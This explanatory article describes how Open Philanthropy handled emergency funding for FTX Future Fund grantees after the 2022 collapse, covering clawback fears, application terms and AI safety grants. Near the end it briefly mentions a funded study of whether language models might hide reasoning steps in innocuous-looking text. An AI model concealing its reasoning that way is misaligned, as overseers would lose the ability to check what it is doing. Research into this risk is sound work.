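# Open Philanthropy's emergency funding for grantees of the FTX Future Fund, 2022–2023

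## What did the collapse of the FTX Future Fund leave unpaid?

The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking programme that ran from February to November 2022, funded work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including research on the safety of artificial intelligence. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX failed in November 2022, the Future Fund closed too, and researchers, students and charities lost grants they had been counting on. Open Philanthropy, an older and larger grantmaker that supported much of the same work, paused most of its own new grants in these fields that week. On 16 November, it invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it for funding.

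### How the Future Fund gave

The Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's businesses. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also put major sums into the foundation. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had co-founded effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where donations do the most good and give there. The team planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion. Its interests included AI, catastrophic pandemics, economic growth and relations between the great powers.

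The team's stated aim for its first year was to test ways of giving money away at scale, and it seriously tried two. The first was an open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications. The second was "regranting", in which the team gave budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, who proposed grants to people they knew of. Staff screened each proposal, mostly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. Staff also made grants that they had found themselves.

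The FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by its June 2022 public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | about $31M | 60 grants, $11M |
| Open call | 69 (4% of applications) | about $26M | 15 grants, $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | 1 grant, about $5M |

(The update also puts the open call at $27 million in places, presumably because of rounding.) The total kept rising over the summer and had reached $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

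Most of the money went to a few large recipients. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the June total, while 119 grants of under $50,000 came to about $2 million. The number of small grants matters for what came later, because a person living on a $30,000 grant has no reserves when it disappears.

AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants but only $20 million of the $132 million, and about four in five of the AI grants came through regrantors. The larger grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine at Cornell University to do theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Another grant provided up to $490,000 for a summer school in machine learning and safety for up to 100 students. Smaller grants included $42,600 for Andi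 Peng's salary and computing costs, $37,500 for Thomas Kwa's research, and more than twenty grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mainly in AI safety. The Future Fund did not separate technical AI safety from the rest of its AI category, so grants for technical work within that category totaled at most $20 million as of June.

*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a news item published after the collapse by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a higher figure of $30 million for the Future Fund's money earmarked for AI safety. The two figures are compatible because the fund kept making grants for the five months between the June update and the collapse, but "earmarked" may also include money the fund set aside and never awarded. The article separately lists the $500 million that the AI company Anthropic received from FTX, which was not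 part of the Future Fund's grants.

### The week of 7 November 2022

On Monday 7 November, Bankman-Fried was still insisting that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." *Rise and fall of crypto exchange FTX*, a Reuters timeline, covers the rest of the week. Binance, a larger rival, said on Tuesday that it planned to buy FTX and on Wednesday that it would not. On Thursday, FTX suspended withdrawals and Bankman-Fried sought a rescue package of up to $9.4 billion. By then, customers had rushed to withdraw $6 billion in 72 hours, according to DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns*.

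The rescue never came, and on Friday 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned as its chief executive (Morris 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law shields a company from its creditors while a court oversees what happens to its assets. The filing also covered Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and nearly 130 other affiliates. Prosecutors later accused him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda.

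The Future Fund's staff had already resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022), they told grantees that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money. Press accounts disagree about the day. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) gives Thursday 10 November, while Kahn and Reuters give Friday. The announcement is timestamped 02:04 on 11 November, which would have been Thursday evening in the United States if the forum's clock ran on universal time. In that case, grantees learned that they had lost their funder some hours before FTX was formally bankrupt.

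The unpaid total is known only roughly. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cites one anonymous person familiar with the fund, who said that about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive. The fund's published list of grants is a poor check on that figure because the fund updated it quarterly, so it lagged behind the real commitments. The list also included at least one declined grant: MITRE, a research organisation, had turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapons and asked the fund to remove the entry.

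It is also hard to tell from the $90 million figure how much AI safety funding went unpaid. If AI's share of the unpaid money matched its share of the June total, about 15%, the gap would have been around $14 million. But there is no particular reason to expect the shares to match, since small grants to individuals may have been paid faster or slower than large grants to institutions.

### Who was affected

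Some grantees had received nothing. Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover about £27,000 a year in fees and an £18,000 stipend. The money had not arrived by November. He told Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, that his college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and that he left on 1 February after failing to find one. Grantees in his position might in theory file claims in the bankruptcy court. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that anyone with a binding agreement could qualify as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone the company owes but who holds no collateral. She doubted that much would be left for such creditors,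 especially those who had never deposited money on the exchange.

Other grantees had received part of the money and had planned around the rest. For example, Building a Stronger Future, a sister fund that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother, had promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics. Kahn reported that ProPublica got a first instalment in February 2022 and then heard that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica said it would carry on with other resources, which would have been harder for an organisation with a single funder and staff already hired.

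Some grantees had been paid in full but did not know whether they could keep the money. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 in August. It told Bloomberg News that it had not spent the grant and had no immediate plans to. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from North Dimension, a company that turned out to be one of the entities in the bankruptcy.

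These grantees feared clawback, a demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money that the company paid out before it failed. The estate is the pool of assets from which creditors will be repaid, and the law lets its managers undo certain earlier payments to enlarge the pool and divide it more fairly. The most common version, a "preference claim", covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about 11 August 2022 onwards. Open Philanthropy's counsel expected that the estate would "probably" ask for all or part of such payments back at some point. One commenter on her post reported that lawyers had called preference claims against Future Fund grantees very unlikely to apply. Someone pointed out in reply that both could be right, because a demand letter costs almost nothing to send.

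Money received before August was at less risk, but it could still be subject to a "fraudulent conveyance" claim, which alleges that a company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. These claims can go back two years, and the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so every grant it had paid fell within that period. The counsel described these claims as harder to prove and less common, more likely to be aimed at large or irregular transfers, and possible even against a recipient who had done nothing wrong.

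The estate also had two years in which to sue, so grantees deciding in November 2022 whether to pay the next month's salaries out of their grants could not know whether they would have to return the money. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, without mentioning the Future Fund by name. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, told Howcroft in April that none of those he had spoken to had yet received a formal demand. Letters came later, some to people with grants of under $50,000, according to *FTX examiner report*, a forum post on the bankruptcy examiner's findings. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, a figure that covers donations from the whole FTX group. The deadline for new suits appears to have passed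 without an extension, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* concludes that grantees who had neither been sued nor signed an agreement to extend the deadline should be safe from suits.

Some grantees gave more weight to moral obligations than to legal ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would leave the money unspent until it could hand it over responsibly. In 2024 ARC added that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

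ARC said that returning its grant was easy because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was more complex for organisations that had already spent their grants and had little chance of raising more, especially if the money had gone to projects they would never have started without FTX. A grantee that gave back $1.25 million needed to replace it just as much as one that had never received it. Grantees that returned money for ethical reasons or out of legal caution therefore added to the demand for replacement funding, on top of the roughly $90 million that had never been paid out.

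### Why they turned to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away money that comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple expect to spend nearly all of their fortune on philanthropy in their lifetimes. Part of Open Philanthropy's work concerns global health. In 2022 it called another part "longtermist", after the view that the long-run future of humanity deserves heavy weight in decisions now. The three longtermist areas were risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community.

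With the Future Fund gone, Open Philanthropy was the largest remaining funder of this kind of work. The two had been close. Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran the Future Fund, which had copied Open Philanthropy's 10% limit on what universities could charge for overheads. Grantees therefore knew to turn to Open Philanthropy, and its counsel described "an onslaught of questions" within days of the collapse. She could not answer most of them, because some were outside her expertise, some required legal advice that she could give only to Open Philanthropy, and some depended on facts that nobody yet had.

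The funds that Open Philanthropy directed were not invested in FTX or otherwise exposed to it, according to *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022). Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, published this set of questions and answers on 10 November, a few hours before the Future Fund team announced its resignation. Open Philanthropy's assets had shrunk over the previous year, chiefly because the stock market had fallen, but it still expected to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist areas over the coming decades.

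The two funders' areas only partly overlapped. Of the 262 grants in the Future Fund's June update, 167 were in AI, biological risk or effective altruism, the categories closest to Open Philanthropy's three areas. Those 167 came to about $84 million of the $132 million total. The other 95 covered areas such as economic growth, forecasting, space governance and support for exceptionally talented people. Some of those grantees could perhaps argue that their work fit one of Open Philanthropy's three areas. An AI safety researcher with an unpaid grant already worked in a field that Open Philanthropy funded, but it was uncertain whether the work would meet the standard that Open Philanthropy was about to raise.

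## How could grantees apply while most new grants were paused?

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants but kept considering urgent requests that looked strong. Its call of 16 November gave the Future Fund's grantees a quick way to make such requests.

### The terms of the pause

Karnofsky announced the pause on 10 November 2022, in a post that also said Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. On 13 November he added that FTX had very likely committed fraud, but none of his marked additions concerned the pause. The Future Fund's team had not yet resigned when he first published the post, so he wrote that if the FTX Foundation stopped funding its grantees or greatly cut back, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose between and would have to fund a smaller share of them. Open Philanthropy's own assets had also fallen, and the number of people doing longtermist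 work was growing.

Open Philanthropy therefore had to raise "the bar", the lowest expected value for money at which it would make a grant. Karnofsky described the bar as general guidance, rather than a number, on which requests grantmakers should fund generously, consider carefully or reject. He did not yet know how far it had to rise or how many projects the change would affect. Until that was clearer, he paused most new commitments in all three longtermist areas. A grant approved under the old guidance might have used money that Open Philanthropy would soon want for something better. He expected no immediate changes to its global health work.

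Karnofsky hoped to have more clarity within "a month or so". Many applicants would have to wait about that long, but he thought Open Philanthropy would probably fund them within three months. Programmes that were already taking applications stayed open, though staff would leave most new applications unread for the time being.

During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still honour its existing commitments and give its core grantees whatever they needed to avoid serious disruption to their work. It would also make some new grants, mostly where a request was time-sensitive and seemed highly likely to meet the new bar for funding, and small grants had the best chance of approval.

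A researcher funded only by the Future Fund had no existing commitment from Open Philanthropy and was not one of its core grantees, so only the exception for time-sensitive grants could apply. When Karnofsky addressed whether Open Philanthropy would help FTX Foundation grantees in financial need, he wrote that it would consider those who worked in its focus areas alongside its other opportunities, and that it was still evaluating time-sensitive requests. Six days later, in its call for applications, Open Philanthropy promised priority to applicants who met the exception's two conditions, which were that their cases were urgent and that their work seemed highly likely to fall above the updated bar.

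The pause lasted about seven weeks. It ended once staff had enough internal guidance on the new bar, but Open Philanthropy didn't announce this until 30 January, about a month later, because the public notice took time to write (Karnofsky 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). Anyone relying on its public statements would therefore have believed through most of January that new grants were still on hold.

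### Who could apply

Bastian Stern, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, published the call for applications. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (Stern, 2022) invited applications from grantees who had not received some or all of the money that the Future Fund had committed to them. Grantees who had been paid could also apply if they wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. The call was also open to anyone whose funding FTX's collapse had disrupted in some other way, such as a person waiting for money from an organisation that had planned to pass on part of its own Future Fund grant.

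Open Philanthropy was least certain about grantees who wanted to return money. It had not decided how to treat their requests, and it did not know whether there would be legal obstacles to returning funds. It encouraged them to apply if in doubt but warned them not to assume that it would fund them or agree with them about the right thing to do.

In the comments under the call, staff interpreted the criteria generously. One commenter asked about an organisation that did not want to pay its employees with money that might be clawed back or turn out to be morally tainted. A staff member replied that such an organisation should apply and that the wording was meant to cover it. Another commenter asked about grantees who had lost money but could keep going for months without it, and they could apply too. Urgency therefore affected how soon an applicant would get an answer but was not a condition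 of applying. In this respect, the call was broader than the exception in Karnofsky's post.

The limits on subject matter were stricter. Applicants had to work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist part of the effective altruism community, which excluded much of what the Future Fund had supported. Open Philanthropy's global health team handled a few other cases separately. One of its members wrote that only a small proportion of the Future Fund's grantees worked on global health or animal welfare, and that the team had already contacted those who looked like a good fit. Any grantees the team had missed could apply through the same form.

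The call covered AI safety researchers. A commenter on Karnofsky's post also asked Open Philanthropy to see through a Future Fund prize meant to test and improve the fund's views on AI. On 25 November, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy would run something similar in early 2023.

### The form and the wait

Applying took very little work. One prospective applicant had expected to revise an earlier proposal, explain how the project would have an impact and give evidence that it would succeed. A forum user named Vael, who had already filled in the form, replied that applicants were instructed to write nothing new and to attach only what they had sent to the Future Fund. The form had also included boxes for a description of under 20 words and another of under 150, but both were gone when Vael looked again. Vael guessed that staff would ask for details later. Applicants did have to enter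 the total that the Future Fund had promised them and the amount it had not yet paid.

The short form saved applicants a week of writing at a difficult time and let staff see the size of each funding gap immediately. It also meant that Open Philanthropy first assessed each application using documents written for a different funder. Those documents may have lacked detail for the many AI grants made through regrantors, since the Future Fund's staff had screened those grants only lightly.

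Open Philanthropy gave no closing date. If it was unsure whether an application cleared the bar, it would try to reply by the applicant's stated deadline, or within six weeks if the case was not urgent. It warned that it might take longer while it decided where to set the bar.

Six weeks from 16 November was 28 December, close to the day the pause ended. Someone who applied at once and had no urgent need could therefore hope for an answer at about the time Open Philanthropy was starting to evaluate ordinary applications again, a few weeks ahead of applicants with no connection to FTX. An applicant who needed to pay rent in December stood to gain much more, provided the work was clearly strong. Applicants with an urgent need and a borderline project were in the hardest position, because a decision might have to wait for the new bar.

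### The standard

Open Philanthropy said it would judge these applications by the same standard as any others in its longtermist programmes: whether the work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. Anyone who had lost a Future Fund grant could use the form, but funding was not guaranteed. Because its bar for funding was rising, Open Philanthropy expected to turn down some applications, "possibly a sizeable fraction of them".

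Open Philanthropy's one allowance for the sudden, disruptive collapse was that staff would consider "the benefits of stability and continuity". This is compatible with an ordinary cost-effectiveness test. A project that already has staff, premises and half-finished research will often produce more from the next $50,000 than an equally good project that has yet to start, and it would lose much of what it has built if it closed. But Open Philanthropy did not say how much weight continuity would carry, so applicants just below the bar could not tell whether it would be enough to get them funded.

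Readers of Karnofsky's post had argued over this question in the days before the call. A commenter named Jakob wanted Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending significantly for about a year. He said Open Philanthropy had long complained of a shortage of good projects ready to start, and now many were already running and had been vetted by people it trusted. He also thought it should act as an "insurer of last resort", because founders who lost everything overnight might leave the field or choose safer projects, and people thinking of founding something would notice how the community treated them.

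James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had probably set a lower bar for projects because money was plentiful. Its approval was therefore weak evidence that a project deserved funding now that money was scarce. He also doubted that a rescue would be temporary. With technology stocks down and a year or two of slow growth ahead, some projects might never find another funder, and Open Philanthropy could end up supporting them for years. He preferred to give people in such projects about three months of funding to help them move on to something else.

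Jakob accepted that the bar should rise somewhat. He suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which of its grants they were most enthusiastic about and using the answer as a first draft of what to fund. By then he and Ozden both expected some projects to survive and others to close, and they differed mainly on how far to trust the Future Fund's earlier judgement. The standard in the call was closer to Ozden's position, since Open Philanthropy would assess each project afresh. It gave some weight to Jakob's concern about sudden closures but did not guarantee that it would prevent them.

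"Bridge funding," which suggests short-term money to keep a project going until its next grant, is therefore a loose description of what Open Philanthropy offered. Open Philanthropy did not limit itself to short grants, and it did not promise to replace all or part of what a grantee had lost. It later recorded career transition grants to individuals among the results. These did not continue the original work, and were closer to Ozden's proposal than to bridge funding.

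### Insurance against clawback

Grantees who feared clawback needed protection for money they already had. One commenter on the call asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered guaranteeing some or all grantees against clawback. The commenter thought this might be fairly cheap, because the estate might never pursue most of them, and would spare many people stress and needless caution. But the commenter also noted that a guarantee might make clawbacks more likely.

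A staff member answered that "for various reasons" Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer anything of the kind. A later edit softened this a little with a note that staff were still working out a number of details and that people worried about clawback should still apply.

Another commenter then set out the case against insurance. Suppose someone negligently breaks your leg. You probably won't sue an uninsured philosophy student, because you would struggle to collect and the student could wipe out the debt by going bankrupt. You would be more likely to sue a middle-class tourist, who could pay. If you learn that either of them has insurance, you are much more likely to sue and less willing to accept a low settlement. On this argument, a public guarantee from a foundation with billions of dollars would have given the estate's lawyers more reason to pursue every grantee it covered.

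The commenter nevertheless thought the idea had some merit. Giving a grantee a new $20,000 so that the original $20,000 can stay unspent costs the funder $20,000 even if nobody ever asks for the original money back, while a guarantee costs that much only if someone does. If the chance of that is one in ten, the guarantee's expected cost is $2,000, so a funder might reasonably guarantee a project that it would not fund outright. The commenter also considered grantees who felt morally bound to return money that no court would make them repay. A guarantor could match whatever these grantees returned from their own pockets, so that they would share the cost.

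Someone reviewing applications to a small emergency fund run by Nonlinear, an effective altruism organisation, made a similar proposal. Many applicants had plenty of Future Fund money in the bank but were in practice destitute because they were afraid to spend it. *Insurance against FTX clawbacks* gives an example in which Amy has $20,000 from an FTX grant and pays Bill $5,000 for cover. Amy can spend the other $15,000, and Bill pays her $20,000 if the estate claws the grant back. Bill makes money on average as long as the chance of a successful clawback is below 25%.

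Commenters on this post repeated the worry about lawyers and raised a practical problem. If the estate succeeded against a few grantees, it would probably succeed against many, so Bill would face most of his claims at once and might go bankrupt. Open Philanthropy could have survived that better than a small insurer could. One commenter also objected on moral grounds that Amy's unspent money belonged to FTX's customers, and that she should hope to return it rather than pay someone to protect her from having to. The response was that no court had yet found that the money was stolen, and that insurance would make repayment more likely, since Bill's money would still be available after Amy had spent hers.

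Later events give both sides some support. According to the *FTX examiner report* post, the estate's lawyers concluded that pursuing the recipients of the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered. This fits the argument that lawyers pursue recipients who can pay. It also suggests that guarantees for people with very small grants might have cost little, unless the guarantees themselves had led the lawyers to pursue those people. Guarantees for larger recipients would have been more expensive, given how much the estate recovered from nonprofits. The guarantor would have had to keep money in reserve until November 2024, which *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* gives as the deadline for claims against grantees.

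### The appeal to other donors

Open Philanthropy also used the call to look for donors who wanted to help, either through its own effort or a separate one for the same grantees. For logistical reasons, it could reply only to people who thought there was a serious chance they would give more than $250,000, a threshold it later lowered. In a forum discussion that began on 1 December about how small and medium-sized donors could fill the gaps, Stern invited anyone who might give six figures or more to get in touch, but warned that larger and earlier donors might have to come first.

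Stern offered these donors two options. The first was to contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort, which he described as "effectively funging us" (from "fungible"), meaning that the gift would replace money Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent itself. If Open Philanthropy had decided to fund $5 million of these applications and a donor contributed $300,000, the grantees would still receive $5 million, and Open Philanthropy would have $300,000 more for other grants. That might suit a donor who trusted its judgement about where the extra money should go, but not one who wanted more of the Future Fund's grantees to survive.

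The alternative was for Open Philanthropy to forward particular kinds of applications to donors, with the applicants' permission, and let them choose which to fund. A donor who picked an AI safety project would increase the total that grantees received only if Open Philanthropy was going to reject it, because otherwise the donation would again just replace Open Philanthropy's money. The option's value therefore depended on donors knowing which applications were unlikely to succeed.

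On 13 November, Nonlinear opened a fund to give Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). Nonlinear later closed the fund and directed applicants to Open Philanthropy and other funders.

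## How many AI safety grantees were helped?

The best available figure, about 50 grants, is the recollection of Ajeya Cotra, who made them while a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2026 that she had made "50 different grants" in "maybe six weeks or so" after the call went out. The recipients, often academics and sometimes AI safety nonprofits, did technical research. Many worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, or on adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. Open Philanthropy appears never to have published its own total.

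### One grantmaker's count

Cotra was speaking about three years after the event and was unsure of the dates. She first placed her earliest grant in mid- or late 2023, then corrected herself to 2022 because the FTX collapse had prompted it. Her figure of fifty is also a round number and may be approximate.

Cotra's accounts from 2023 support the outline of the story but don't give the number of grantees helped. In *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), a recruitment post from October 2023, she wrote that she had begun making grants in October 2022 and "quickly ended up full-time handling FTXFF bailout grants". From about late January 2023 she was running a more normal programme. Elsewhere that year she gave November as her starting month, and said the applicants she had evaluated were mostly academics leading their own research groups, rather than independent organisations started by members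 of the effective altruism community.

Late January was about ten weeks after the call. The six weeks she mentioned on the podcast may have been the busiest stretch, or she may have misremembered ten weeks as six. Fifty grants in six weeks is more than eight a week. Over ten weeks it is five a week, or about one every working day, not counting any applications she turned down.

The number of people who benefited could be quite different from 50, because one grant to a professor may pay several doctoral students and one researcher may receive two grants. The figure also leaves out grants made by Cotra's colleagues. Claire Zabel's team, which worked on recruiting and training people for the field, sometimes funded AI safety too, mostly by paying for people to learn new skills. Luke Muehlhauser led a separate team for AI governance and policy. Stern had also offered to forward applications to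 large donors, who may have funded some researchers. If Cotra remembered her own grants correctly, the call probably led to more than 50 AI safety grants.

It is harder to say what share of the affected researchers this was. Fifty new grants would equal two-thirds of the 76 AI grants that the Future Fund had made by June 2022. That seems high, since some of the 76 had presumably been paid in full and Open Philanthropy had warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. But the 76 exclude grants that the Future Fund made between then and November, as well as people who had lost money indirectly, who could also apply. According to Reuters figures reprinted by CryptoRank, at least 20 researchers at top universities had Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each, and university-linked projects had been awarded more than $13 million. Those figures cover every subject and are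 based on the fund's announcements of awards, so they do not show how much the researchers were still owed.

Cotra recalled "hundreds and hundreds" of people whose money from the FTX Foundation was in doubt. Her description included people outside AI safety, people who never applied, and grantees who already had their money and feared losing it, so dividing 50 by a few hundred would not give a success rate.

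### The grants on record

Only one AI research grant is known to mention the call in its public description. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research led by Professor Tom Goldstein on how neural networks generalise to examples they did not see in training. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the grant as awarded in August 2023.

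The Maryland grant paid about $117,000 a year for three years, so at least one academic received much more than a few months' money to wind down a project. It came nine months after the call, when the application form was still open and Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund more applicants. Cotra's six weeks in the winter of 2022–2023 therefore did not cover the whole programme, and her 50 grants may not include this one.

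The other published figure is $753,162 in career transition grants to individuals, which support people while they move to other work. Open Philanthropy recommended these grants to "a number of" Future Fund grantees but did not say how many. There would have been about 30 recipients if the average grant was $25,000, or about ten if it was $75,000. The total covers people from all the fields in the call, and Open Philanthropy filed it under its work on growing the community, so the share that went to AI safety researchers is unknown. Open Philanthropy last changed the amount in March 2024, more than a year after Cotra had gone back to ordinary grantmaking.

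The two entries total about $1.1 million, of which only the $350,000 for Maryland is certainly for AI research. The true total is at least that and probably much higher. Open Philanthropy noted beside the career transition total that many other recipients, such as organisations, appeared on other pages of its grants database. If Cotra made close to 50 grants, nearly all of them have either no page or a page that doesn't mention the call.

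Lionel Levine's case shows why the other recipients are hard to identify. Levine, the Cornell professor with the $1.5 million Future Fund grant, is the kind of academic Cotra described. Open Philanthropy recommended $342,645 to Cornell for his AI alignment and safety research, but its description of the grant does not mention FTX. The money may have replaced part of what he lost, or he may have applied in the ordinary way. Without evidence for either, the grant cannot be counted as part of the emergency programme.

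Open Philanthropy continued to support Goldstein after helping him in the wake of the collapse, but his later funding was not emergency money. Good Ventures' *University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* describes a one-year, $218,000 study, led by Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda, of whether language models might hide steps of their reasoning in text that looks harmless to a human reader. Open Philanthropy funded that study through a separate request for proposals.

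### The missing totals

Open Philanthropy has not published the number of applicants or the number it funded, so outsiders cannot calculate the programme's acceptance rate. It has not published the total paid either. Fifty grants the size of Maryland's would total $17.5 million, most of the roughly $25 million that Cotra estimated Open Philanthropy had recommended for technical AI safety in all of 2022. One grant is not enough to estimate an average, and the typical emergency grant was probably much smaller.

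Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, listed the programme among the year's highlights in growing the effective altruism community. The review came out in May 2023, after most of the emergency work was over. It gave figures for new staff (38) and for people who had won prizes for suggesting new causes (more than 150), but no comparable figure for the FTX grantees. Alexander Berger, by then the sole chief executive, also wrote in it that open calls had helped Open Philanthropy find "hundreds of promising grants" to individuals and small projects in its longtermist areas. He did not separate the FTX call from the others, several of which had nothing to do with the collapse.

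About five months after the call, a commenter under Stern's post asked whether the programme had made any grants and, if so, how many and how large. As of August 2026, the comment had no reply. Staff had answered questions in the same thread about eligibility, clawback and a fault in the emailed receipts, but they may have missed one posted so late.

At least one researcher never found a replacement for his grant: Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge doctoral student whose case Howcroft reported for Reuters. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, a summary of the Reuters report, he did not immediately realise that the exchange's collapse would affect him. The published accounts do not mention whether he applied to Open Philanthropy, so his case is not evidence that it rejected him. Had he applied in November, a decision within its six-week target would have come before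 his college's deadline. But staff might have decided that his subject, the philosophy of computer science, fell outside AI risk.

### Fifty decisions in a hurry

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 but had never led a grant before FTX collapsed. She had spent those years writing long research reports, including work on when very capable AI might arrive. After the collapse, staff had many applications to review, and Cotra, who had opinions about technical research, served as what she called "surge capacity".

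Applicants had sent in what they wrote for the Future Fund, and Cotra said that she had to decide very quickly and could not examine anything in depth. She did not discuss individual cases, but she said that most of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants between 2015 and 2022 had relied on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." Many of the emergency decisions probably relied on the same kind of judgement, since a grantmaker can check a professor's publications in an afternoon, while assessing a whole line of research may take months.

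Many of Cotra's recipients were academics, perhaps partly because Open Philanthropy was more cautious about funding new organisations. Cotra explained in 2023 that it had a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a doctorate or change careers. New organisations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, had often brought complications that academic grants did not. A small research group that the Future Fund had helped to launch in summer 2022 would probably have been a slower and harder case than an established laboratory. Another possible reason is that Cotra's colleagues handled many of the non-academic applicants.

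Cotra thought the grants were reasonable bets but found them unsatisfying because nobody had spelled out how the research would lead to safer AI. A full case for an interpretability grant, for example, would identify the technique that the research might produce, explain how developers could use it, and show where it fitted into a plan to stop AI systems from taking control away from people. Cotra wanted to be able to respond if a critic said that interpretability had achieved little in four years, and she did not think "We should support a range of things" was a good enough answer.

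Cotra also gave the case against her own standard. Forming a view on each research direction takes months of reading, writing and conversation, and no money goes out in the meantime. Afterward, the grantmaker will probably still be uncertain and still want to spread the money across several approaches, so it may be better to take advice and do that immediately. She had sympathy for this argument but thought that studying each direction changed the details of decisions in important ways. It also let her work with researchers to find the best version of an idea.

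The argument for speed was unusually strong in the winter of 2022, because a researcher who had to pay a student in January would not be helped by a thorough analysis of interpretability that arrived in June. But the Future Fund's earlier approval did not make up for the lack of depth in Open Philanthropy's review, since the Future Fund's own screening had often been light. Some projects may therefore have received money from both funders in succession without a close technical review from either.

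### A programme with no leader

The emergency work also drew Cotra into Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking, which nobody was running. Daniel Dewey had been the programme's first leader, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by around 2019. By 2020 or 2021 Nick Beckstead was running the team, with Dewey and Olsson on it and Asya Bergal working on it half-time. Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left in 2021. Karnofsky took over the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones, until he moved on to other work and she began working full-time on training and recruitment.

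Beckstead went to the FTX Foundation, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some of the people who had worked on the portfolio also left to go there. The programme had therefore lost experienced staff to Bankman-Fried's charity before it had to deal with the AI safety researchers the charity left unpaid.

Cotra had stayed away from technical grantmaking partly because she disliked how much it relied on rules of thumb. After the FTX grants she decided to take on the programme and try a more deliberate approach. On the podcast she said she became responsible for the whole portfolio in late 2023, but *New roles on my team* puts her in charge from about late January 2023. The January date is more reliable because she gave it that same year, though both could be right if she took over the work some months before she thought of the whole portfolio as hers.

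Cotra led the programme and was its only member of staff for most of 2023. Her first hire, Max Nadeau, arrived in October, when the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each and the team for training and recruitment had eight. She spent much of the year maintaining and renewing existing grants, and had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might move into safety research. The form for FTX's former grantees was still open in August, so technical researchers who had lost a Future Fund grant could apply through it while Cotra had no open call for everyone else.

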